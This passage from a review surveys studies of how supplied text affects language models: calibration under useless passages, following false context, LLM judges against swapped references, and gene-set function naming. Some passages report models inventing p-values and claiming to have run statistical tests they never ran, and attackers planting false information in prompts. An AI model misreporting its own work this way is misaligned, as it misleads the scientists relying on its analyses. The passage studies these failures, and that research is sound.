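Suppose a model answers ten questions about obscure companies. It gives six answers with 90% confidence and gets three right, and it gives four with 60% confidence and gets two right. The first group contributes 0.6 × |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.24 and the second 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.04, so the ECE is 0.28, where zero is a perfect score.

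A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a threshold will work. If the model had given all ten answers with 50% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often report a second figure, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In this example it is 50%, the same as chance, for both versions of the model.

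In *RefusalBench*, expected calibration error ranged from about 0.41 to 0.58 for answers and from 0.23 to 0.52 for refusals. Models gave the highest possible confidence in more than 73% of responses, although only 40–69% were right. *BLUFF-1000* (2025), which tested seven models, also reports that systems with retrieval often do not express less certainty as the evidence gets worse.

### How useless passages affect confidence

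Search results usually mix useful passages with useless ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested how this mix affects the confidence that small open models state in their answers. They gave each model a passage with the correct answer, either alone or with two others. The extra passages, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the test, were irrelevant, related to the question without answering it, or supportive of a false answer.

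The table shows the average ECE over four question sets. The ranges cover different positions for the correct passage.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Correct and two related | 0.14–0.15 | 0.13–0.14 |
| Correct and two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Correct and two contradictory | 0.45–0.53 | 0.46–0.51 |

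Contradictory passages harmed calibration by far the most, because the models often chose the wrong answer but remained about as confident as before. Irrelevant and related passages had a much smaller effect, but they raised the models' average confidence without adding useful information. When Llama received only irrelevant or only related passages, its expected calibration error was about 0.26–0.27.

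Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, varied the number of useful and useless passages given to Llama in English and Qwen in Chinese. They chose the useless passages with a search tool, so these resembled the question. They measured confidence mainly by how often a model gave the same answer in 16 attempts. Instead of ECE, they used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The ten answers in the earlier example would score 0.35.

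| Passages in the prompt | Brier score, English | Brier score, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten useless | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One useful and nine useless | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| One useful and nineteen useless | 0.028 | 0.075 |

Adding one useful passage greatly improved calibration, and then adding ten useless passages made almost no difference. When the models received only ten useless passages, their confidence varied widely, even on questions they had answered reliably without any passages. Their accuracy on those questions also fell, so they were still overconfident overall.

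The published rates for Qwen 2.5 7B also show what happened to its answers:

| Passages in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 57% | 3% |
| Ten useless | 11% | 53% | 36% |
| One useful and nine useless | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Useless passages made Qwen decline to answer far more often, whereas retrieval made the models in Joren and colleagues' study decline less often. These results are compatible because Joren and colleagues' totals include many questions with sufficient text, which removed a good reason to decline. Their models also declined often without retrieval, while Qwen rarely declined without passages, so its refusal rate could hardly fall. Most of Qwen's new refusals replaced right answers, and its number of wrong answers barely fell. It declined more than a third of the questions it could have answered without the passages.

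The two calibration studies are harder to reconcile. Liu and colleagues found that useless passages raised confidence when a correct passage was present. Zhou and colleagues found that models were slightly underconfident on most kinds of question when given one useful passage among nine useless ones. The studies took their useless passages from different sources and measured confidence differently. A model may output a confidence of 95% and still give several different answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

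Zhou and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence, but those results were erratic. With one of their prompts, the English Brier score was 0.208 when one useful passage was accompanied by nine useless ones, and 0.042 with nineteen. Finding out why the studies differ would require testing both measures with the same passages. In these studies, a useful passage affected calibration far more than a few irrelevant ones did.

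Both groups tried to correct the problem with fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues trained models on about 2,000 examples to judge whether each passage was useful before stating their confidence. The training also taught them to ignore irrelevant passages and rely on parametric knowledge when no passage helped. Llama's average ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.27, but accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points. The other three models became better calibrated and slightly more accurate. Parametric knowledge can't supply the missing fact about an unfamiliar entity, so the benefit in that case would have to come from lower stated confidence.

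Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen with useless passages in every example. The target was the right answer if the model already knew it and "I don't know" if it didn't. When they tested it with ten useless passages, wrong answers fell from 53% to 24% and right answers rose from 11% to 33%. But with one useful passage among nine useless ones, right answers fell from 86% to 64%, while wrong answers fell only from 14% to 13%. The training had taught the model to decline questions it couldn't answer from memory, even when the answer was in the prompt. This is a serious fault for unfamiliar entities, because the model can find the answer only in the added text.

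## Context that is false or contradicts what the model believes

Added text can be wrong as well as incomplete. A registry may hold an outdated entry, or a search may return the record of another company with the same name. A model that knows the entity well may notice the mistake, but one that doesn't has little to compare the text with, so we expect it to follow a false record as readily as a true one. Recent experiments mostly support this, although most models in them also followed a single false sentence about a famous entity.

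### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined two scores for how far added text changes a model's answer. The persuasion score belongs to a context:

persuasion = sum over possible answers of p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀)

Here p₀ is the probability that the model gives an answer without the context, and p₁ is the probability that it gives the same answer with the context placed before the question. A persuasion score of zero means the context did not change the probabilities of the model's answers. An entity's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score of many contexts for one question about that entity.

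Suppose a model must choose between Leeds and Sheffield as Marrowby's home and gives each a probability of 50%. One context raises Leeds to 90%, and another raises Sheffield to 90%. Each has a persuasion score of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, so Marrowby's susceptibility, the average of the two scores, is also 0.37. Suppose the model also places a famous company in the right city with 95% probability. A true context raises this to 99%, and a false one lowers it to 91%. The persuasion scores are about 0.025 and 0.014, which average to a susceptibility of about 0.02.

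Neither score depends on whether a context is true. In the example, the false statement about Marrowby is exactly as persuasive as the true one.

Du and colleagues tested 122 kinds of question, such as what a country's official language is. For each kind, they took 50 real entities from a public knowledge graph and had GPT-4 invent 50 more. They ran the questions on Pythia, a family of small research models. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, context changed the answers about real entities significantly less than those about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions and 61 with yes/no questions. The smallest model showed no significant difference, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real entities.

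The researchers also counted how often each entity appeared near the right answer in the training data. Susceptibility tended to fall as the count rose, but the rank correlation was weak, at −0.23.

The susceptibility scores are also only indirect evidence of what a false record would do. Only 6 of the 600 contexts for each kind of question mentioned any given entity, so an entity's score mostly measures how much statements about other entities affect the answer. That is closer to the effect of irrelevant passages on confidence than to the effect of a false statement about Marrowby.

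### Grading against a wrong reference

Researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers. This judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate matches the reference, so it doesn't need to know the answer itself. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reference contradicts what the judge has learned.

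They took questions from four sets, including PopQA, and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same set. A question about goalkeepers might have its answer changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The judge then graded two sentences against the swapped reference. It should reject the one that gave the original answer and accept the one that gave the swapped answer.

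Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. In the random-swap tests, the judges in this table were right at least 96% of the time with the original references, where the paper reports a figure. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy they lost after the swap.

| Judge | Natural Questions | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
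| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the 50% that a judge would score by rejecting every answer. Accuracy fell most on candidates that matched the swapped reference, and the judges often marked these candidates as incorrect. Plausible swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy less, by between 8 and 22 points.

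Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not solve the problem. That fits the ordinary Qwen models, where larger versions were sometimes worse, but it fits GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 poorly, since both lost far fewer points than the other judges in the table. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the failure is probably smaller in today's best models than the paper's conclusion suggests.

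The judges could follow the procedure. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the reference, the drop almost disappeared. The judges also deferred more to the reference on questions about fast-changing facts, which they were less likely to have learned firmly.

To test the effect of fame, Lee and colleagues swapped in one of the 50 most popular or 50 least popular people in PopQA, measured by Wikipedia page views. The famous names caused a much larger drop for every judge. A judge knows enough about Elizabeth II to see that she is the wrong reference for the goalkeeper question, but it probably knows nothing that rules out Izumi Iimura. The researchers varied the fame of the person in the added text, but not the fame of the question's subject.

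They also tried to repair GPT-4o's grading with different prompts. These are the average drops over the four question sets, in percentage points:

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36 | 14 |
| More direct instructions | 24 | 12 |
| Worked examples | 34 | 16 |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 39 | 8 |
| Written reasoning, with several attempts combined | 41 | 6 |

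More direct instructions reduced the problem, but most of it remained. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the judge to write out its reasoning first, helped with plausible swaps. With random swaps, it made grading worse on three of the four sets, and on SciQ the drop grew from 49 to 66 points. Lee and colleagues found that when the reference differs greatly from what the judge has learned, writing out its reasoning tends to make the judge rely even more on its own knowledge.

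### Testing the inference on obscure subjects

If stored knowledge makes a model resist added text, the model should accept falsehoods about obscure subjects more often than about famous ones. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this with 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by page views. He put one false sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film.

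Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The subject's popularity made little difference for four of the five models, which followed the false sentence for 97–100% of the least popular subjects and 94–99% of the most popular. Only Llama 4 Maverick followed it clearly less often when the subject was popular, 72% of the time instead of 95%.

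The models accepted nearly as many falsehoods about famous subjects as about obscure ones. This agrees with the PopQA finding that a bad passage can cause a model to answer wrongly about a popular subject when it would otherwise have answered correctly.

A subject's popularity mattered more when the model had already given an answer. In another run, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the next message presented the false sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed. Claude then followed the false sentence 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%. All five models followed it less often when the subject was popular. Llama followed it for 85% of the least popular subjects and 54% of the most popular.

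A model's stored knowledge may therefore not protect it much unless the prompt leads the model to use it. This could also help explain the grading failures, because asking a judge whether an answer is correct invites it to consult what it knows. But asking for the model's own answer first could cause errors with unfamiliar entities. If the model guesses that Marrowby is in Sheffield, it may then resist a true record that places the company in Leeds. Jeripity Venkata used only false sentences, so his experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

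A model can follow the text even when the person described has a very familiar name. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short descriptions of ordinary people, such as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, and gave them the names of 995 public figures. They told Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna to label each person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text. The models recognised 93–99% of the famous names, but they never chose the famous person's details when the text contradicted what they knew.

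These results may not hold when the question is worded differently. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that the effect of a topic's frequency varies between models, and that rephrasing a question can substantially change how much a model relies on memory.

Longer and more convincing falsehoods can also override a model's knowledge. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 identified 96% of a set of false claims as false when given no evidence for them, but only 59% after two rounds of the researchers' method for fabricating evidence.

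### Subtle falsehoods in reasoning tasks

In those experiments the false text usually contained the false answer. A false record can also mislead a model by supplying one false premise for a longer argument. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tests this with 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each question has one version with a true supporting statement and several with a false one, and none of the statements reveals the answer.

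In one question, the model must pick which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point. The true statement is that branching in a molecule generally weakens certain forces between molecules, while the false one is that branching strengthens them and raises the boiling point. The researchers tested 18 models and collected ten responses to each prompt. Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false statements. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%.

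Larger models generally lost more points, which the researchers call a "strong-model trap". In the Qwen2.5 family, this is mostly because larger models had more right answers to lose. The smallest model lost 4.0 points from 24.6% and the largest lost 8.0 from 52.2%, so each lost about 15–16% of its right answers. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, larger models also lost a bigger share of their right answers than smaller ones did.

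The type of falsehood also mattered. In the three scientific subjects, statements that were false for the particular case lowered scores by 9.4 points on average. Statements that broke a general rule lowered them by 7.4, and discredited theories, such as the idea that waves travel through an ether, by only 1.8. A false record about Marrowby is most like the first type. A model may know that physicists abandoned the ether, but it has no general knowledge it could use to check whether Marrowby makes violins or scalpels.

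The researchers also classified how each response dealt with the false statement:

| Model | Used it | Bypassed it | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 55% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33% | 28% | 39% |

Correcting the false statement didn't guarantee a right answer. Qwen3 235B had the best record, but it both corrected the falsehood and answered correctly in only 25% of its responses. In one response, a model used the false statement that humans cannot make any vitamins in the body and concluded that none of the four vitamins offered was right, although the answer was niacin. Its reasoning followed from the supplied text but was still hallucinated, because it relied on an invented fact.

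To bypass or correct a false statement, a model needs knowledge from the question or from its training. It usually lacks that knowledge about an unfamiliar company, so these scientific questions probably understate the danger of a false record. However, the results compare false statements with true ones, not with the question alone, so some of the 7.7 points may reflect help from the true statements rather than harm from the false ones.

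### Errors that prompts do not correct

A model can also have fixed ideas about its task. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to label online messages as toxic or not, using five sets of messages that defined toxicity differently. They started with a prompt that only named the task, then added the official definition, labelled examples or both. They also tried software that improves prompts automatically.

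These additions corrected only 34.8% of the original errors. The better prompts corrected 52% of the errors when a model had stated 60–70% confidence in its wrong label, but only 21% when it had stated more than 90%. Adding the official definition raised average accuracy only from 80% to 82%. Even a three-step conversation that added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider corrected just 19% of the errors.

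The models did respond to the prompts. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition written for a different set of messages, narrow definitions made the models label too few messages as toxic and broad ones made them label too many. Average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so users had no warning that the definition was wrong. Models that were easier to correct with a good definition were also easier to mislead with a bad one.

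Some of the uncorrected errors may instead come from ambiguity in the task. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) finds that better prompts reduce errors specific to a particular model but barely affect those caused by ambiguity. People often disagree about whether a message is toxic, so no prompt could make a model match every official label. The nine models are also fairly old, and GPT-4o-mini is the only one from OpenAI.

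A model's existing beliefs can override the context in this way even when none of them are about the company in question. For example, the model may have a fixed belief about what makes a business "exposed" to a tariff, such as belonging to an industry that uses metal. A more detailed record of Marrowby's products would not necessarily change that belief.

### Deferring to the record or flagging the conflict

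A model has good reasons to defer to the text it receives. A record may be newer than the training data, and a company's private files may contain unpublished facts. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should follow the reference even when it looks wrong, because facts change and some test sets contain deliberately false answers. A judge that overrules the reference no longer measures what its user asked for.

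Wang and Song make a similar argument about labelling. If the task is to record what a text contains, a label the text doesn't support is invalid even if it is true. In their experiment, when a description used a famous person's name but left out personal details, GPT-5.6 Luna often supplied the famous person's details. Compared with invented names, famous names made it 17 percentage points more likely to give the remembered occupation, 15 points more likely to give the age and 7 points more likely to give the country. Of these unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so a fact-checker who looked up the name would have approved them.

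The other two models didn't do this. Promising Luna a bonus for specific answers raised the rate by a further 12 points. A one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a famous name eliminated the effect, and so did replacing the name with a placeholder. In some cases, though, both changes made gender labelling less reliable. The same mistake could occur if a famous company were also called Marrowby Instruments. The model might follow every line of the violin maker's record and still fill the gaps with facts about the famous company.

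The argument against always deferring to context is that some of it is wrong or malicious. *Memory vs. Context?* notes that models should resist false information that an attacker has planted in a prompt. In *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026), one passage recommends treating toothache with motor oil and sandpaper. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". GPT-4o, acting as the judge, rejected an answer that repeated the passage, on the grounds that the advice was dangerous. That decision broke the grading rules, but a patient would want a model to object to such advice.

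Sun and colleagues argue that whether a model should rely on a passage or its own knowledge depends on the task, and they tested whether models can switch between the two when told to. They first identified answers that each model gave consistently, then supplied passages that agreed with or contradicted those answers. GPT-5.2 did not reliably follow either instruction. When told to use only its own knowledge, it kept its earlier answer 89% of the time with an agreeing passage, 72% with an implausible contradiction and 34% with a plausible one. When told to use only the passage, it was about 31 percentage points less accurate with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage.

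The 34% shows how strongly a believable passage can pull a model away from its own answer against instructions. It doesn't measure factual accuracy, because the plausible contradictions came from questions with more than one acceptable answer. In a similar test, Jeripity Venkata told five models to use their own knowledge, and they still gave the false sentence's answer between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

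The model can flag the conflict by giving the record's answer and noting that its training data suggested a different one, so the user can check. Sun and colleagues tested a version of this by supplying two passages that disagreed and asking for an answer that covered both. GPT-5.2 scored 60 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 67 when it wasn't, so it often omitted or misstated at least one side. Flagging also produces false alarms when the record is right and the training data is out of date. For most advice to people, a false alarm does less harm than a silent error, so flagging seems the better default. A model used as a judge or labeller should follow the text it is given and report any disagreement separately.

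Flagging conflicts between the record and the model's memory does little for an unfamiliar entity, because the model has no memory of it. Errors in the record have to be detected in other ways, such as through a registration number that doesn't match, a second independent source or an inconsistency within the record.

Without such a check, the number of confident errors depends mainly on how accurate the database is. Suppose every record answers the question and the model always follows it. With the earlier penalty of four points per wrong answer, answering from the records then scores higher than declining every question only if fewer than 20% of the records are false. A developer can estimate that share by checking a random sample of records by hand.

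## Naming the shared function of a group of genes

Biologists often need to work out what function a group of genes shares. For example, an experiment might show that 50 genes are more active in tumour cells than in healthy ones. A database can supply facts about each gene, but a language model still has to work out what the genes do in common. Studies have reached different results on how much the added facts help, partly because they scored the answers differently and because several took the facts and the answer key from the same annotations.

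### The Gene Ontology and the enrichment test

The Gene Ontology (GO) is a public catalogue of more than 40,000 terms for what genes do, arranged from general to specific. "Limb morphogenesis", for example, comes under "limb development". Curators read the scientific literature and create links, called annotations, between genes and the terms that describe them.

Biologists usually interpret a list of genes with an enrichment test, which doesn't involve a language model. For each term, the test calculates how likely a random list of the same length would be to contain at least as many genes with that annotation. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Enrichment Analysis with GraphRAG*, give the standard formula:

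p = sum from i = k to the smaller of K and n of [C(n, i) × C(N − n, K − i)] / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of genes in the background, meaning all those the experiment could have detected, and n is the number on the list. K is the number of background genes with the annotation, and k is the number of those on the list. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Suppose that 200 of 20,000 genes help to build the insulating sheath around nerves, and that a list of 50 genes includes five of them. A random list would include 0.5 on average, and the probability that it would include five or more (the p-value) is about 0.00014. But a researcher who tests 6,000 terms could expect almost one result that extreme by chance. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of terms, which gives about 0.000008. Five genes are too few to meet that cut-off,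 but seven would be enough.

The test often returns dozens or hundreds of overlapping terms, and someone has to turn them into an explanation. The test also can't find a function that curators haven't recorded. Researchers hoped language models could help with both problems.

### Names, summaries and ontology text

Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2023), in *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, built a system called TALISMAN (formerly SPINDOCTOR). They compared three versions of the same prompt on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date. One version gave only the gene symbols. Another added a narrative summary of each gene, written by curators of the RefSeq database. The last added text that software had generated from each gene's GO annotations.

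The researchers prompted the model to "perform a term enrichment test" and report what the genes had in common. They included an example in which one gene is involved in "toe bone growth", another in "finger morphogenesis", and the shared term is "digit development". The model had to list only statistically over-represented terms, write a summary and suggest a biological mechanism. Software then matched the listed terms to GO. The researchers didn't ask for GO's numeric identifiers, because GPT models often make up plausible ones.

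Joachimiak and colleagues collected 70 sets of 3 to 200 human genes and made a noisy copy of each set by replacing 10% of its genes with random ones. They used the results of a standard enrichment test on the same genes as the answer key. A model's term counted as correct if it matched a term in the key or was a broader or narrower version of one, so a vague answer could still count.

In the table, precision is the share of the model's terms that matched one of the enrichment test's ten strongest results. Recall is the share of those results that the model found.

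| Model and added text | Found the top result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ontology text | 86.5% | 48.6% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4, names only | 79.9% | 50.7% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4, narrative summaries | 75.7% | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| GPT-3.5, ontology text | 69.8% | 46.7% | 26.5% |
| GPT-3.5, names only | 81.2% | 54.3% | 37.1% |
| GPT-3.5, narrative summaries | 74.0% | 51.7% | 31.0% |

Ontology text raised GPT-4's recall and slightly lowered its precision. The text contains official terms that GPT-4 might not have produced unaided, so the model can list more of the significant ones. But the text also includes each gene's other functions, and the prompt contains no background genes for comparison. If ten of the 50 genes on a list help control other genes, that may look like a shared theme, although a random list could easily contain as many. GPT-4 probably listed some terms like this.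 The differences between its three versions were small, and none was statistically significant for precision or recall.

GPT-3.5 did worse on every measure with ontology text than with names only. It could accept only about 4,000 tokens, so the software cut the end off each description to fit them all in. In a set of 200 genes, each description would have had fewer than 20 tokens. These cuts may explain part of the drop, but GPT-3 had the same limit and found the top result more often with ontology text than without it.

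The lists of terms were also unstable. When the researchers changed the marker at the end of the prompt from three hashes to three equals signs, GPT-4's old and new lists overlapped by only 17–22% on average, measured as shared terms divided by all distinct terms in the two lists. For example, two ten-term lists with three terms in common overlap by about 18%. A biologist who ran the prompt once would have seen a fairly arbitrary selection of the possible answers.

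### Invented statistics and swapped descriptions

Joachimiak and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's terms that had no matching annotation for hallucinations and found none. Their standard was lenient, because a term passed if it reasonably described any one gene in the set, even if it wasn't something the genes had in common.

The explanations were less reliable. Some included made-up p-values, whether or not the researchers had asked for them. One response included a note that its terms were "statistically over-represented" and that another function had narrowly missed the cut-off, although the model had run no test. This is hallucinated reasoning even where the terms are right, and the added gene descriptions could not prevent it because they contained no statistics. The prompt also made this more likely because it included an instruction to perform a calculation the model could not do.

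In another experiment, the researchers paired the symbols of genes involved in breaking down sugar with descriptions of unrelated genes, such as ones that help cells absorb material. The model summarised the descriptions and did not use what it had already learned about the symbols. This agrees with the finding that models given a false sentence about a famous subject usually answer in line with it.

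However, models don't always put supplied evidence ahead of memory. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents analysed gene data that researchers had altered to support a different answer. When the agents could see the real gene names, they followed the altered data in 54% of cases in one comparison and 48% in another. When codes replaced the names, these figures rose to 93% and 89%. The results probably differ from TALISMAN's because a description states a gene's function outright, while an agent has to work it out from data and can fall back on what it remembers. The tests used only ten tasks.

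### Lists with nothing in common

TALISMAN's scores don't show whether a model will decline to name a shared function when the genes have none. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2024) tested this using only gene names. The prompt asked for a short name for the shared function, a supporting analysis and a confidence score from 0 to 1. If its confidence was zero, the model was supposed to answer "System of unrelated proteins".

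GPT-4 declined to name 87% of the random gene sets and named 98% of the real ones with high or medium confidence. The enrichment test did about as well on the random sets, finding nothing significant in 85% of them. Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct, two other models of the time, often reported confidence in their names for random sets.

Four scientists also checked 403 sentences from GPT-4's analyses of 20 gene sets found in experiments. They could verify 354 (88%). Of the rest, 15 assigned a gene to the wrong function and 34 were speculation. That is about two or three unsupported sentences per analysis, even though the model was free to decline. For example, GPT-4 wrote that the gene WDTC1 helps to regulate cell division and cell death, but the gene actually marks proteins for disposal and plays a part in obesity.

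Newer experiments suggest that this caution depends heavily on the prompt or the model. In *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a modified version of the same method with GPT-4o. They asked for up to five possible functions for each of 4,146 gene sets, then gradually replaced the genes with random ones. GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.75 for the real sets and 0.69 when every gene was random. Asking for several functions may have made the model less likely to decline, but GPT-4o may also be less cautious than GPT-4.

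Tan and colleagues' own method detected the random genes much better. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The method compares the embedding of a proposed function with those of gene descriptions written from published research, and accepts the function if the genes on the list match it clearly better than other genes do. It accepted 83% of GPT-4o's proposals for the real sets, 43% when half the genes were random and 6% when all of them were. The gene descriptions therefore helped to identify confident errors after the model had answered, even though they weren't in the prompt.

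### Checking a draft against databases

*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also brings in facts after the model has answered, but then asks the model to revise its answer. GPT-4 first writes a name and an analysis from the gene symbols alone. The system then splits this draft into claims, for example that six named genes take part in a type of cell signalling. For each claim, it uses the gene symbols to search some of 18 databases, then labels the claim supported, partially supported or refuted.

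GeneAgent first checks the proposed name and revises it if necessary. It then checks the name again, along with the claims in the revised analysis, and writes a final version. The evidence and decisions from each round form a verification report.

Across 1,106 gene sets, GeneAgent's names were only slightly closer than GPT-4's to the official names. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, GeneAgent averaged 0.705 and GPT-4 0.689 for sets taken from GO. The averages were 0.761 and 0.708 for groups of cancer proteins, and 0.736 and 0.722 for sets from MSigDB, a public collection of gene sets.

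Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect when they repeated TALISMAN's task on the 56 MSigDB sets. They gave GPT-4 the gene symbols alone, with TALISMAN's ontology text, or with GeneAgent's verification reports. A term counted as correct only if its wording exactly matched a significant result from g:Profiler, an online enrichment tool.

| Added text | Terms listed | Matched | Unmatched | Share matched |
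|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 348 | 195 | 153 | 56.0% |
| Ontology text | 410 | 282 | 128 | 68.8% |
| Verification reports | 367 | 296 | 71 | 80.7% |

GPT-4 listed about 100 more matching terms with the reports than with names alone, and fewer than half as many unmatched terms. Wang and colleagues treat the unmatched terms as possible hallucinations, but some may be correct functions worded differently or functions that fell short of statistical significance.

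GeneAgent checked 15,903 claims across all the gene sets. It labelled 84% supported, 1% partially supported and 8% refuted, and reached no clear decision on most of the rest. It found at least one unsupported claim in 794 gene sets and revised its output for 703 of them. These numbers describe the drafts and the checking, so they don't show how many false claims remained in the final versions.

Human reviewers checked GeneAgent's decisions on 132 claims from ten sets against the evidence it had retrieved, and judged 122 of them (92%) correct. The 92% therefore measures how well GeneAgent interpreted that evidence, and a decision could count as correct even if the databases were incomplete. The sample was also unusual, because GeneAgent had refuted 21% of the claims in it, compared with 8% overall.

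Incomplete databases caused some of GeneAgent's mistakes. An earlier preprint, also titled *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), gives two accurate names that the system wrongly rejected, "EGFR Signaling Pathway Regulation" and "Prostate Cancer Progression". The system also approved a wrong name, "Catecholamine Biosynthesis". The published paper attributes the rejections to the databases' limited coverage and the approval to a search of an unsuitable database. Little-studied genes have few annotations, so true claims about them are particularly likely to go unsupported.

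### Why the two studies disagree

Ontology text lowered GPT-4's precision from 51% to 49% in TALISMAN's tests but raised it from 56% to 69% in GeneAgent's. Both studies used GPT-4 with TALISMAN's prompt and ontology text, but their gene sets and scoring differed.

Joachimiak and colleagues compared the model's terms with only the ten strongest results from the enrichment test, while Wang and colleagues accepted any significant result. If GPT-4 copied a significant annotation that ranked fortieth, this lowered its precision in the first study and raised it in the second. Ontology text contains many of these lower-ranked terms, so this difference alone could reverse the result.

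Exact matching also favours models that have seen the official wording. In one TALISMAN example, the genes were linked to a nerve disorder and the enrichment test's top results included "myelination". Given narrative summaries, GPT-3.5 answered "myelin sheath maintenance". Joachimiak and colleagues considered the two terms essentially the same, but their software couldn't match the model's answer to the GO term. A model that sees only gene names is likely to score lower for the same reason, particularly when every word has to match.

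Half of TALISMAN's gene sets were also noisy copies, while GeneAgent's 56 had no added noise. Nobody has rescored one study's answers by the other's rules, so we don't know how much each difference contributes. The results are compatible if ontology text mainly helps a model list real annotations in the official wording and does less to help it pick the most important ones.

### Copying the answer key

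This raises a more serious objection to both studies. TALISMAN's answer key was the output of an enrichment test, so the test itself would score 100%. The test used GO annotations, and TALISMAN's ontology text came from them too, so a model could score well by copying terms that appear in several descriptions. Joachimiak and colleagues acknowledge that with ontology text the model is "essentially regurgitating existing annotations".

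Using names alone doesn't fully avoid the problem. GO annotations also appear on Wikipedia, in other gene databases and in GitHub repositories, so models were probably trained on many of them. Wang and colleagues point out that their gene sets were released in 2023 or later, while GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, but a new release can contain annotations that have been public for years.

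Wang and colleagues masked some of GeneAgent's databases so that it could not look up the answers. When they tested it on GO sets, they removed access to g:Profiler, which searches GO. When they tested it on MSigDB sets, they removed an MSigDB collection from Enrichr, another enrichment tool.

This is a reasonable safeguard for the naming test, although other databases may contain much of the same information. It works less well for the comparison that produced the 80.7%, because those 56 sets came from MSigDB but the answer key came from g:Profiler, and the published description of the masking doesn't mention removing g:Profiler for them. GeneAgent normally retrieves g:Profiler's top five results for a gene set, so its verification reports could have contained terms from the answer key, in exactly the wording needed to match. The 80.7% is therefore weak evidence that checking claims improved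 the model's biological reasoning.

Copying can still be useful, because a biologist may want a readable summary of known annotations, and a model that copies them accurately makes fewer things up. But the score then measures how closely the model's answer matches the database, and a wrong or missing annotation would affect both the prompt and the answer key.

To test for overlap, Tan and colleagues used 136 GO terms and 141 pathways (sets of genes that work together) that curators had added to MSigDB after the research behind the gene descriptions was published. Their best embedding model linked genes to the right function for 98% of the new GO terms, the same as for the older ones. For pathways, the figure fell from 96% for the older ones to 91% for the new ones. In a stricter test, where the right function had to rank in the top 5% of all the functions tested, performance held up for GO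 terms but fell from 73% to 60% for pathways.

Copying from a shared source therefore explains little of their results for GO terms, though it may have helped with pathways. The separation isn't complete, because new terms can describe old discoveries. The method also scores only functions that someone has already proposed. A similar test of a language model would give it older gene descriptions and ask it to name functions that curators recorded later.

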